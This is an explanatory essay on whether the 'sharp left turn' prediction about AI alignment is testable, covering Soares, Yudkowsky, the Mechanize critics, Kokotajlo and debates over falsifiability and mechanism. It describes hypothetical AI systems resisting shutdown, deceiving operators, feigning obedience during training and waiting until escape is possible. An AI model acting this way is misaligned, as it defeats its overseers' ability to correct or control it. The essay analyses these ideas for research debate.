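# Is the sharp left turn too vague to test? The objections and the replies

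## What the sharp left turn claims and what its critics object to

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but the properties that kept it doing what its developers wanted do not carry over. Nate Soares named the prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. The term is now common in the field. The *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical safety research, defines it as a scenario in which capabilities spread across many domains while the alignment of earlier stages does not carry over.

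People disagree about whether anything like the sharp left turn will happen, and also about how Soares and his allies state and defend the prediction. Critics say that the prediction is too vague to be right or wrong, that nothing could count against it, and that the argument for it assumes its conclusion.

### Training, generalization and alignment

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train these networks by gradient descent instead of writing their behaviour by hand. They choose a measure of how badly an output misses its target (the loss), run the network on examples, and calculate whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. They then adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Each round replaces θ with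 θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, η is a small step size, and ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This procedure finds parameters that score well on the training examples, but it does not specify what kind of computation inside the network produces the good score.

A network generalizes when it keeps working in situations unlike those in its training. For example, a network trained to add three-digit numbers generalizes if it can also add twelve-digit numbers, which it couldn't do if it had only memorized its training examples.

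An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a robot told to clean up a room that contains a carefully built house of cards. The robot needs ability to clear the floor, but it needs something other than ability to spare the cards, which the instruction did not mention.

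### Soares's account of the turn

Soares begins by guessing that some team will build an AI system that generalizes well enough, and far enough beyond its training, to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it more or less threatens the whole world by itself. The team need not have trained it for its most impressive feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

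The second part concerns alignment. Soares writes that the system's alignment properties "are revealed to be shallow" and fail to generalize "in the same stroke" as its abilities leap forward. On this account, the failure comes with the leap, so developers would have no time to watch for it in a system they already knew to be powerful. "Revealed" also implies that the alignment was already shallow before the leap, when nobody could see it.

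He gives two reasons, in less detail than his description. First, he argues that AI systems tend to be drawn toward effective ways of thinking (he calls this an "attractor well"), but that nothing similar draws them toward the goals developers prefer. Second, he points out that natural selection favoured apes that reproduced, yet the humans it produced invented condoms.

Soares illustrates the order of events with an invented developer called OpenMind. Its staff train a variety of systems in video games and simulations, and find it easy to make them pursue an objective that the operators state in English. To get the systems to accept shutdown, the staff train them to let characters who represent the operators remove them from play. They also train the systems not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, because they want systems that don't tear up their surroundings. When the staff pose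 moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent in a particular circumstance, the systems learn the correct answers as easily as any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy and that they must have been lucky.

Then one of the systems takes the turn. OpenMind had corrected an error in which the system convinced itself that bad situations were unlikely. This correction, which concerns the system's beliefs rather than its aims, generalizes without trouble. But the training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

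In this story, every test before the turn gives good results. The staff would have seen the same results if alignment really were easy, and much of the later disagreement over evidence starts from this similarity.

By the sharp left turn, Soares means an AI system reaching intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself into a better one and the better one does the same again, is one way to take the turn. He does not think it is the only way, since humans outstrip the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* similarly describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, although they evolved under no pressure to do either. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a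 machine with that capacity.) Soares does not claim that the alignment problem is beyond human powers, and he compares it with sciences that people have mastered before. He predicts that alignment will fail "by default", in the absence of technical solutions that he thinks almost nobody is looking for.

In particular, the failure would undermine developers' ability to direct a capable system at an objective they choose, and the system's corrigibility, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares borrows a test for both from his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great ability, copying a strawberry rather than something else shows that the developers can direct the system, and stopping afterward shows that it is corrigible.

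Soares admits that the text is informal. He cut it from a longer draft with Bensinger's help, was "not terribly happy with it", and introduces the central paragraph as a summary of his point "instead of arguing for it". He does address one reply. Some people tell him that a larger actor, such as a state, would already have a slightly weaker AI and would use it to keep any single system from taking control of the future. Soares answers that the arrival of humans put a sharp kink in the curves of what animals could do. He lists the usual rejoinders but doesn't pursue them, and ends by remarking that not believing in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it.

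In a follow-up post, Soares asked how a series of research plans, most of them labeled with the names of researchers he associated with them, would fare at the turn. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, and he asked how the truthfulness would survive the turn. Another was to train a second network to report what the first one knows. He replied that the reporting network might stop working just as the first network's concepts changed out of recognition. He concluded that most of the field either assumes the hard problem away or works on something else. He conceded that the people in his dialogues were imaginary and that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans. Soares thus uses the sharp left turn as a test for research plans as well as a forecast, which gives researchers whose plans fail the test a practical reason to ask exactly what it is.

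### The source in *AGI Ruin*

The idea is slightly older than the name. It appears in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022.

The argument there starts from the fact that developers cannot train a lethal system by letting it kill its operators, scoring that outcome as bad and adjusting the parameters. They have to train the system while it is too weak to cause irreparable harm, and the alignment they achieve then has to carry over to a system that could. Yudkowsky calls the first operation at that dangerous level the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to try again after a failure. He adds that training a network hard on an exact loss does not give it the aim of minimising that loss.

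The argument then distinguishes abilities from aims. When a system has a false belief, it makes wrong predictions, "reality hits back", and gradient descent corrects the belief. But if a system's aim matches the developers' aim on every training case and differs elsewhere, its outputs in training are just what the developers wanted, so nothing corrects the aim. Such training therefore improves beliefs in a way that generalizes widely, but constrains aims only on the cases it covers. *AGI ruin* summarizes the claim: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

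The next item on the list repeats the conclusion under a different condition, that capabilities start to generalize "at all". Yudkowsky also sounds less certain than Soares. He writes that fast gains in ability "seem likely" and "may" break many of the conditions for alignment at about the same time, while Soares writes that alignment will "predictably" fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares set a very low standard for alignment. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system that carries out its task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and Soares is willing to call such a system safe. Alignment in the ordinary sense, where a system does what its developers intend, is a much higher standard, and a reader who has it in mind will look for different evidence.

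### Three complaints that critics run together

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) show how easily the complaints merge. They criticize a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which draws a similar line between AI before and after it becomes too powerful to correct. They object that the book doesn't state its premises clearly, offers no theory that data could refute, and relies on parables and weak analogies. They argue that the theory is unfalsifiable whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims when new evidence comes in or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to repair the theory.

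A claim is vague when it is unclear what would make it true. "Next summer will be warm" is vague because it gives no temperature, so two people could disagree in September about whether it came true. It can still be tested, because snow throughout July would refute it. It also isn't circular if the forecaster has good data on ocean currents. Critics who call the sharp left turn vague ask how far abilities must spread, how fast, and how much of a system's alignment must fail before the event counts as having happened, and a definition would answer their objection.

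A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific theory. Many scientists repeat the requirement, although an article in Scientific American treats its status as the defining feature of science as partly folklore. A precise theory can still be unfalsifiable. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022), a formal study of the concept, finds that the general framework of Newtonian mechanics is in a strong sense unfalsifiable by observations of motion. Newton's second law, F = ma, is exact, but if we film a moving body, work out its acceleration a, multiply by its mass m and call the product the force, the equation holds however the body moved. The theory starts to rule out observations once we add a rule that fixes the force independently, such as the law of gravitation.

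The complaint about the sharp left turn is that no observation made before the event would count against it, a question Soares raises in a footnote. A claim can also be falsifiable in principle but impossible to test usefully for now, like a forecast for the year 2100. Barnett and colleagues mean something close to this when they call a theory that is only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". To answer the objection, a defender has to name an observation that could be made before the event and would count against the claim.

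An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that nobody would accept unless they already accepted the conclusion. A claim on its own cannot do this. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will carry a ten-tonne lorry, which is a precise claim that anyone with a lorry can test. Asked for a reason, the engineer answers that the bridge is strong enough for every vehicle up to ten tonnes, but has no measurement or calculation to support this. Anyone who doubted the first statement will have the same doubt about the second. In the case of the sharp left turn, critics mainly suspect that the comparison with evolution presupposes that AI training will go the same way, instead of giving a reason to think so. Only independent support for the premise would answer that suspicion.

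None of these faults shows that a conclusion is false. The engineer's bridge may be sound. Astronomers expect that in the very distant future, other galaxies will have receded too far to be seen from ours. Someone who then said that those galaxies exist would be right, even though no telescope could confirm it. A critic who proves such a fault shows only that the argument gives no reason to believe the conclusion, or that the claim as stated gives too little information to act on.

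### The parties

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger defend the prediction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu press the complaint about evidence hardest. They write for Mechanize, an AI company whose work, they report, their critics expect to destroy the world. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes the comparison with natural selection. The title of Beren Millidge's 2024 essay, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, reverses the central sentence.

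Others share Soares's worry but are unhappy with how he put it. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes reviews both camps. He thinks evolution is a poor analogy for making AGI and offers a different one, but he is still mostly pessimistic. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, by Vika (Victoria Krakovna), Varma and colleagues (2022), aims to make the idea more concrete as a threat model, a description of how a harm would come about that people can use to prevent it. A reviewer commenting on Soares's post ranked it among the most important LessWrong posts of 2022 but complained that people in the field kept reading it and missing the part about how alignment would break.

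## The objection that the theory makes no testable predictions

In 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy in which it said openly that it wanted to shut down AI development. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, replied that he appreciated the frankness but disagreed with the estimate of risk behind MIRI's position. He believed several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the whole world pauses. His own estimate was below 20%.

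Barnett also wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely offer novel predictions about what will happen before the disaster, which makes their theories look unfalsifiable. He wanted a forecast that followed from MIRI's theory and that other people would not have made anyway. AI's continued improvement can't favour MIRI's theory over others, because plenty of people with other theories expect it too.

The demand for testable predictions depends on how confident the theorist is. Someone who understands intelligence well enough to say with high confidence how AI development will end presumably can also make claims about how training shapes a system's aims and how abilities grow. Those claims apply to earlier systems too, so they ought to yield forecasts about them that an outsider can check. If they yield none, it is hard to see where the confidence came from. Barnett starts from a low probability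 of doom because earlier technologies have not led to it, and he wants evidence before he raises that probability.

He also described the theory as he understood it. A developer builds an AGI that is a single agent with lasting goals of its own. It improves rapidly, perhaps by redesigning itself, until it can do almost anything physically possible. Its goals turn out to be almost unrelated to the ones its developers tried to instil, even though they trained it on human data and inspected it in many situations. Then it kills everyone. The claim about goals is the closest to the sharp left turn, and if it is true, one would expect weaker systems trained the same way to show some sign of the mismatch, unless something hides it.

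A former MIRI researcher replied that many claims in this summary could change and the outcome would still be bad. He wrote that he believed something close to the first step but had little idea how or when a company would build such an agent, and that his belief didn't require him to know. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants dates and technical designs, but Barnett would have accepted any distinctive forecast.

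Another defence is that people expect disaster because nobody understands how advanced AI will work, so it is no surprise that they make few predictions. On this view, a claim that nobody can check in practice is only hard to check, and becomes suspicious when someone makes it with high confidence. But ignorance of how AI will work is a good reason for caution and a much weaker reason to put the chance of disaster above 80%. Barnett's demand for predictions is therefore a bigger problem for Soares, who wrote that alignment will "predictably" fail, than for Yudkowsky, who wrote that fast gains "may" break the conditions for alignment.

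### The Mechanize essay and how much of it carries over

Barnett made the case at greater length with Erdil and Besiroglu in a November 2025 essay. The three founded Mechanize and have a commercial interest in automating work, while the book they criticize calls for international action to stop anyone from building superintelligence. That is a good reason to check their account of the book, but it doesn't affect whether the theory makes testable predictions.

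Barnett and colleagues want a theory that has some support from existing systems, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They report that the book's chapter on misalignment contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no research on trained models. They also think one observation fits the theory badly: millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and developers keep giving it new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

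Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that a model repeatedly trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever drives it. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poisoning seriously without specific evidence. If we dismissed good behaviour whenever a bad motive could also explain it, we would have to dismiss everyone's good behaviour. But we know from long experience that coworkers hardly ever poison each other, and we have no such experience with machines more capable than their makers.

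The essay's best-known passage compares the book's method to theology. Barnett and colleagues mean that Yudkowsky and Soares theorize about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, support the theory with long chains of abstract reasoning, explain their concepts through allegory, and arrive at a final reckoning in which humanity either solves alignment or dies. They distinguish this from simply being wrong. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because it starts from observation, however badly interpreted.

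Critics compare the theory of AI doom to theology, partly because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning. Physicists also used such reasoning to work out the properties of black holes long before anyone had observed one. But they started from general relativity, which had already accounted for the orbit of Mercury and correctly predicted how far the Sun bends starlight. The critics' more serious objection is that the theory of AI doom has no comparable empirical success.

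Only part of this applies to the sharp left turn. The book's thesis is that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences alien to ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* reconstructs the core argument, which starts from the premise that AIs have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rated behaviour in training. That premise doesn't require a leap in ability. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares play down the speed of change, comparing AIs to captive dragons that will roast their keepers once they are grown, however slowly they grow. If abilities spread slowly and evenly, this would count against a sudden turn but barely affect the book's thesis. The essay's discussion of whether chatbots misbehave in alien or human ways also concerns the book more than the turn.

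The complaint about "before" and "after" does carry over, since the book and Soares's account both divide events at the point where developers can no longer correct a failure. All available test results therefore come from before that point, while the prediction is about what happens after it.

Barnett and colleagues question why anyone should expect such a sharp line. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where the AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Developers could find and fix problems during this period. They say OpenAI made its language models much more compliant between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way.

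If that middle range exists, developers could test the sharp left turn within it by watching whether their methods fail as their systems' abilities widen. Some people who expect a turn also expect such a period. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* predicts that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and adds the cynical forecast that people will waste that time. In this version, the evidence would arrive in time, and the danger is that nobody would act on it.

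The replies to the essay that are easy to find come from readers rather than MIRI's staff. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a LessWrong post by S.K., goes through the essay line by line. S.K. answers the complaint about missing premises by summarizing most of the book's chapters in a sentence or two each. On the absence of plots by AI models, S.K. replies that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. S.K. adds that models may know when someone is testing them, and might not rebel unless they knew they could escape.

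This explains why people don't catch AIs plotting, but it is also a large concession to the objection. If the theory leads us to expect no plots from weak models, then good behaviour, including the lack of plots, can never count as evidence against it. S.K. would need some other observation to test the theory.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where another user reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader raised a different defence, arguing that some risks follow from logic. A person can describe a strategy by which an AI would feign obedience during training, even if current models can't carry it out, and the reader thought it silly to answer such an argument by citing a lack of empirical evidence. The description does show that the strategy is possible, but the high estimates of doom also depend on how often training would produce an AI that uses it.

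Another commenter there addressed the claim that MIRI had foreseen how modern systems misbehave. In a 1998 bicycle simulation, researchers rewarded a learning program for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Specialists knew about this kind of failure before MIRI existed, so foreseeing it can't count as the novel prediction Barnett asked for.

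### Are endpoints easier to predict than paths?

Yudkowsky replied that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a cop-out, because the near future is usually easier to predict than the distant future. For example, we can predict the weather three days from now better than the weather ten days from now.

One reader countered that we can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single value, and that the climate of 2040 is still easier to forecast than the climate of 2100. Even that has exceptions, as the reader showed with the Gulf Stream. Suppose it will collapse at some time before 2095, with even odds that this happens by 2050. Then we can be more than 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100, while for 2040 the odds might be 60 to 40. (The reader admitted to stretching the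 statistics.)

The clearest example in the exchange is a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. It has an even chance of surviving each minute, no matter how long it has already lasted, so its chance of surviving for t minutes is 2⁻ᵗ. Nobody can predict whether it will decay in the first minute or the fourth, but its chance of surviving an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or roughly one in a billion billion. The endpoint is almost certain even though the path is almost entirely unpredictable, so Yudkowsky's principle is sound in at least some cases.

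The prediction that the atom will have decayed within an hour works because a decayed atom stays decayed and an hour is long compared with the half-life. The certainty depends on that half-life. If the half-life were an hour, the atom would have an even chance of lasting the hour, and if it were a day, the chance would be about 97%.

Physicists can't predict when a single atom will decay, but they can measure a half-life by counting decays in a large sample. Out of a million atoms with a half-life of one minute, about 500,000 should decay in the first minute, and the count should rarely be off by more than 1,500. A physicist who counted 400,000 would have to reject the stated half-life. The decay law therefore makes precise predictions about how many atoms will have decayed at any given time, and anyone with a detector can check them. Predictions about the first dangerous AI can't be checked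 this way because there is no large sample to count.

We can also be confident that the present situation with AI won't last without knowing whether it will end in catastrophe or in lasting control. Radioactive decay can involve the same kind of uncertainty. About 89% of potassium-40 atoms turn into calcium and about 11% into argon, so we can be sure that a given atom will decay eventually and still not know what it will become. To work out the odds of each outcome, we need the rates of both routes, not just the half-life. Barnett made a similar point when a reader brought up chemical reactions, whose stable final states are easier to predict than the steps in between. He replied that chemists have strong reasons to expect an equilibrium, and that he had seen no comparable argument about AGI. Even if there were one, it would take more evidence to show that everyone is dead in that equilibrium.

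The book uses gentler examples in its introduction, in a passage on "easy calls" and "hard calls" that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. It is an easy call that your lottery ticket won't win, though nobody can predict the winning numbers, and that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can trace its molecules. Here too, the forecasts rest on something other than our ignorance of the details. We know roughly how many combinations there are in a lottery. We have watched ice melt, and the physics we use to predict that it will be gone in ten minutes also lets us predict that the water will cool in the meantime, which we can confirm with a thermometer.

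In *Resources for Part II*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the book's long story about a fictional AI is not a prediction, because each choice they made in writing it may be plausible while the whole quickly becomes unlikely. For example, a story with ten turns, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, has less than a 3% chance of coming true as told. They argue that many other paths lead to the same outcome. That may be true, but the improbability of one story is not evidence about how the others end. We would need a reason that applies to nearly all of them, and the only one offered is the theory of training that the critics want to see tested.

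One of Barnett's readers argued that people can predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. The reader's example was Leonardo da Vinci, who correctly guessed from birds that people would fly, long before anyone had a workable design. Barnett agreed that one can know in this way that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. But a probability of doom above 80% is a much stronger claim. The equivalent claim about aircraft would be that most early passengers will die, and the example of birds doesn't support that.

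Instead of asking for predictions in general, critics could more fairly ask for forecasts about earlier times that follow from whatever makes the predicted outcome likely. A theory should yield some of these, but it needn't answer every question a critic thinks of. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will appear next week, but not what colour it is. Similarly, people who forecast early in the Covid-19 pandemic that millions would have caught the virus in five months also had a figure for the second month, though they couldn't say how hard it would be to make a vaccine.

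The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* also uses Covid-19 to criticize numerical estimates of extinction risk. Epidemiologists fed data on hospital admissions into models and then compared the results with actual deaths. Researchers know that they can make current AI models behave deceptively in the laboratory, but they have no model for converting that finding into a 15% chance of extinction. Each new sighting of an asteroid narrows down its orbit because everyone accepts the same law of gravity, while the parties to the AI dispute disagree about what the underlying law is.

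Defenders have one good reply to the astronomer, which is that the signs a correct theory predicts may appear only after the point of no return. The commenter who raised this also made a forecast that could be tested sooner, that a fairly safe AI able to do many office jobs will probably come before any deadly one. He doubted that it would persuade anyone if it came true, and he was surely right, since people who expect no disaster forecast the same thing.

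People can sometimes test a claim about an event before it happens. *When is "unfalsifiable implies false" incorrect?* collects true claims that people could not have tested in advance. It leaves out the claim that a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will miss, because a simplified model that most people would accept is enough to demonstrate it. The Moon moves at about one kilometre per second, so it travels some 260,000 kilometres during a three-day flight. Similarly, a model of training that both sides accepted, and in which alignment failed as abilities spread, would demonstrate the sharp left turn.

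### Kokotajlo's burning house

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thinks that critics misuse falsifiability. He describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He doesn't expect the sharp left turn to be very sharp and so doesn't find the idea very useful, which gives him less stake in it than most of its defenders have. Barnett told Kokotajlo that he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made many detailed predictions about the next several years.

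Kokotajlo argues that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. His example is a cartoon of a dog in a burning house. One group predicts that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter, and the dog will burn to death. A second group thinks the fire will go out, and the first group's theory makes plenty of predictions that can be tested against theirs. A third group agrees that the fire will grow and the room will heat up, but thinks the dog will somehow survive. The first and third groups expect to see exactly the same things until the last moment, so if either theory is unfalsifiable relative to the other, both are.

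Kokotajlo thinks the pessimists did make testable predictions. They predicted that AGI would come within a lifetime and that it would act as an agent rather than a tool, and people who doubted this could have proved them wrong. Some optimists now make the same predictions and disagree only about the outcome, so he thinks they can't fairly fault the pessimists because the two views don't differ before then. He would rather say that, unfortunately for everyone, both theories make the same predictions until it is basically too late, so we have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity and the quality of the arguments.

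The critic Kokotajlo was answering had compared predictions of AI doom with prophecies of supernatural punishment. The critic argued that we would ask a prophet for miracles before putting on sackcloth, and that people who dropped that standard in the past gave away their possessions for nothing. Kokotajlo replied that everything depends on whether AI resembles the fire or the prophecy. He is right, but this means his own comparison can't settle the matter, because we know that fires kill dogs from past fires.

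Another participant denied that falsifiability is symmetric, and gave three theories about the colour of the sky. The first is that the sky is green, the second is that it isn't, and the third is that it may be either. Seeing a blue sky refutes the first theory and seeing a green one would refute the second, but no colour could refute the third. On the ordinary definition, only the third is unfalsifiable, even though all three differ in what they lead us to expect.

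Kokotajlo replied that scientists rarely refute a theory with one observation, and that evidence usually shifts their confidence gradually. The permissive theory can lose support in this way too. Suppose the sky is equally likely to be green or blue on that theory, while on a rival theory it is certain to be blue. A blue sky is then twice as probable on the rival theory, so someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now favour the rival by two to one. The permissive theory loses support because it also allowed for a green sky, even though a blue sky doesn't contradict it.

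The two sides use "unfalsifiable" in different senses. Kokotajlo is right that when two theories imply the same observations, those observations can't favor either one, so it is odd for either side to call the other's theory unfalsifiable. But the sky example shows that theories also differ in how much they rule out, and a theory that rules out very little can't earn much support from observations it allows. The sharp left turn could have this problem even if the observations don't favor the optimists' theory over it.

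*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* discusses an older version of the charge. The complaint is that when critics refute one route to extinction, a new one appears, so no amount of evidence will ever be enough. One reply on that page is that falsifiability doesn't work this way, and that evidence could lower the probability of even an unfalsifiable theory. The sky example supports the reply. But evidence can lower the theory's probability only if its defenders say how probable each observation is under the theory, and people who add a new route after each refutation have not done so.

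### What each side rules out before the threshold

If falsifiability is relative, the optimists should also say what evidence would count against their view. Barnett and colleagues hold that developers will keep AI safe by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults they find. They don't name an observation that would make them abandon this view. They come closest in their remark about plots, which implies that regularly catching ordinary models trying to kill people would count against it. They describe the failures listed by Yudkowsky and Soares as human-like and rare, but don't say how common such failures would have to become before they stopped counting as rare.

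A sympathetic reader of their essay noticed that the sceptics, too, disagree about why AI will turn out safe. Some think alignment is easy, while others think it may be hard but that people can control a misaligned system. In this reader's view, they all expect people to develop and test AI until it is safe, as they did with earlier technologies, even if it is unclear which techniques they will use. This also predicts an endpoint without specifying the path to it, so anyone who rejects such predictions from pessimists should be uneasy about this one.

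Still, the optimists' view does make testable predictions. If repairs work, a fault that developers fix in one model should not keep coming back in more capable ones, and serious failures should become rarer as abilities grow. If the old methods worked less and less well in successive models, that would count against Barnett and colleagues. Continued success would count less against Soares, because his invented company got excellent results right up to the turn. Evidence from before the threshold could therefore do more damage to the optimists' view than to his, provided that the optimists commit to their forecast. Critics can fairly count this in the optimists' favour, although it doesn't make them right about what happens after the threshold.

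In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both act helpfully in typical cases, so only edge cases can distinguish them. They think the edge cases look worrying. But if bad behaviour in edge cases supports their theory, good behaviour there has to count against it to some degree. One reader of the Mechanize essay was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have changed their minds if none of the cases they list had ever happened. If that reader is right, the cases illustrate the theory without testing it.

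Other pessimists have tried to make predictions. One predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. Someone could refute this by producing such a theory. But optimists expect trial and error to be enough, so they can accept the prediction too, and it doesn't distinguish the two views.

The sympathetic reader suggested that fully understanding what goes on inside a network might provide a test, because it could show whether a well-behaved model was only pretending. He thought this was a very high bar, and a pessimist could still reply that future systems will be built differently.

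One pessimist has said it would be significant evidence against his view if an AI based on something like current methods could perform a very demanding intellectual feat in most fields, about as easily as GPT-4 writes a graduate-level essay, while staying as safe as a language model. This answers Barnett, because such an AI could appear before any disaster and the pessimist expects that it won't. The weakness of this test is its high bar. A critic replied that very few people alive could perform such a feat without help, and asked for a lower bar, since pessimists themselves cite ordinary humans as proof that general intelligence is possible.

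## The objection that no mechanism is given

One way to make the sharp left turn testable in advance is to describe the process that would produce it, because people could then look for parts of that process before it finishes. Critics complain that Soares and his allies haven't described one.

A full explanation needs one cause that makes an AI's abilities spread far beyond its training and another that stops its alignment from spreading with them. With only the first, we could end up with a very powerful system that still does what its developers want, and with only the second, a disobedient system that can't do much harm. Soares also expects both to happen at the same time, so the causes have to be connected.

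### What readers found missing

Under Soares's follow-up post, one reader tried to reconstruct the argument from four possible causes and asked which steps were missing. The first was that training might give a system a different aim from the one its developers scored it on, and the second was that a system might tamper with its reward signal or grab resources. Researchers already have examples of both in existing systems, so the reader couldn't see why Soares concentrated on failures that arise only with AGI. The third was a sudden jump in abilities, which the reader argued would make a wrong aim more dangerous without creating one. The fourth was that a system might learn so much between one step of gradient descent and the next that developers couldn't correct it in time. The reader accepted that this would defeat many safety methods, but asked why such learning should be especially likely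 to go wrong.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, thought the sharp left turn was unlikely but wanted to know if he was wrong. He said he had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky expected it.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, objected that the idea of a "capabilities well" didn't help him until Soares explained what it looked like and why particular alignment methods would fail in it. His own team writes down specific ways an AI's abilities could reach far beyond its training, then asks whether a proposed alignment method would still work. For example, a network might learn a model of cause and effect that holds everywhere, or go on learning by trial and error after its release. Christiano had found real problems this way, but none that looked fatal.

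### The attractor argument

Soares does offer a mechanism. He thinks good reasoning is an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, just as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about adding up apples. A system that has absorbed this structure can use it on tasks it never trained for. Its goal, however, is a free parameter, which means that learning to reason well does not determine what the goal will be.

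In a toy model, let x be a system's way of reasoning, x* the best way of reasoning, and g the system's goal. If training pulls x toward x* at a rate k and does nothing to g, then dx/dt = k(x* − x) and dg/dt = 0. Reasoning improves whatever the goal is, which accounts for the spread of abilities. But the goal stays where early training left it, so a system that started with the right goal would keep it. Treating the goal as a free parameter therefore explains why nothing repairs a bad goal, but not why good behaviour would break down.

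Soares's proposed mechanism relies on instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps with almost any goal. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown interferes with achieving it. Soares expects a capable reasoner to override the habit, much as the development of arithmetic corrected people's earlier mistakes in addition.

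The attractor argument works if the habit of accepting correction was added to a system with a conflicting goal. If accepting correction is part of the system's goal, better reasoning will only make the system better at it. The result therefore depends on which goal the system had before it began sliding toward the attractor, and the argument doesn't establish that.

Some readers doubted that the attractor exists. One had looked for foundations of good reasoning and kept finding less than expected: probability theory didn't settle how to form beliefs, and the scientific method was too imprecise to be a final answer to anything. Soares partly replies in his original post that humans haven't moved very far toward the attractor and can still do things chimpanzees can't. He needs only a pull toward greater capability, even if nobody can identify where it ends.

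A reader asked a harder question. Granted that science has a logical structure, and that the consistent pursuit of goals, which includes avoiding shutdown, has another, why should an AI become consistent in its goals before it becomes superhuman at science, or at the same time? The reader imagined someone arguing, before the industrial revolution, that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, so people who harness huge amounts of energy will soon be able to make huge amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. By E = mc², 70 kilograms takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what the whole world uses in four days. Similarly, an AI might acquire a lot of scientific skill with very little of the drive that worries Soares.

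Others proposed that values have attractors too. One reader described a network trained by reward as overlapping parts that specialize in different situations and value different things. To act consistently, the parts have to bargain, weigh their values against each other and look for cases where a proposed compromise would go badly wrong. The reader thought this process was so close to moral philosophy that the pull toward it might be stronger than the pull toward ability. But the same reader expected corrigibility to generalize very badly.

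A defender of Soares replied to this kind of suggestion that the width of each attractor is what matters, and compared abilities to the Grand Canyon and human values to a teacup. Ronny Fernandez argued that the widths differ because the idea of an ideal agent has a short description, while human values have a long one. If each extra bit of description halves the chance of hitting a target, 100 extra bits make a hit about 10³⁰ times less likely. But gradient descent doesn't pick networks at random in this way, and a network trained on human writing has already learned much of what a description of human values would contain. It might need only a short pointer to that knowledge, and Fernandez doesn't estimate the pointer's length.

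Researchers could test parts of the attractor argument by training networks on unrelated tasks and checking whether they develop the same internal methods of reasoning. They could also give increasingly capable systems identical training to accept shutdown, and measure whether it holds up less well in the more capable ones. The argument would support a sharp turn only if the training became less effective much more rapidly above some level of capability.

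### A more coherent agent inside the network

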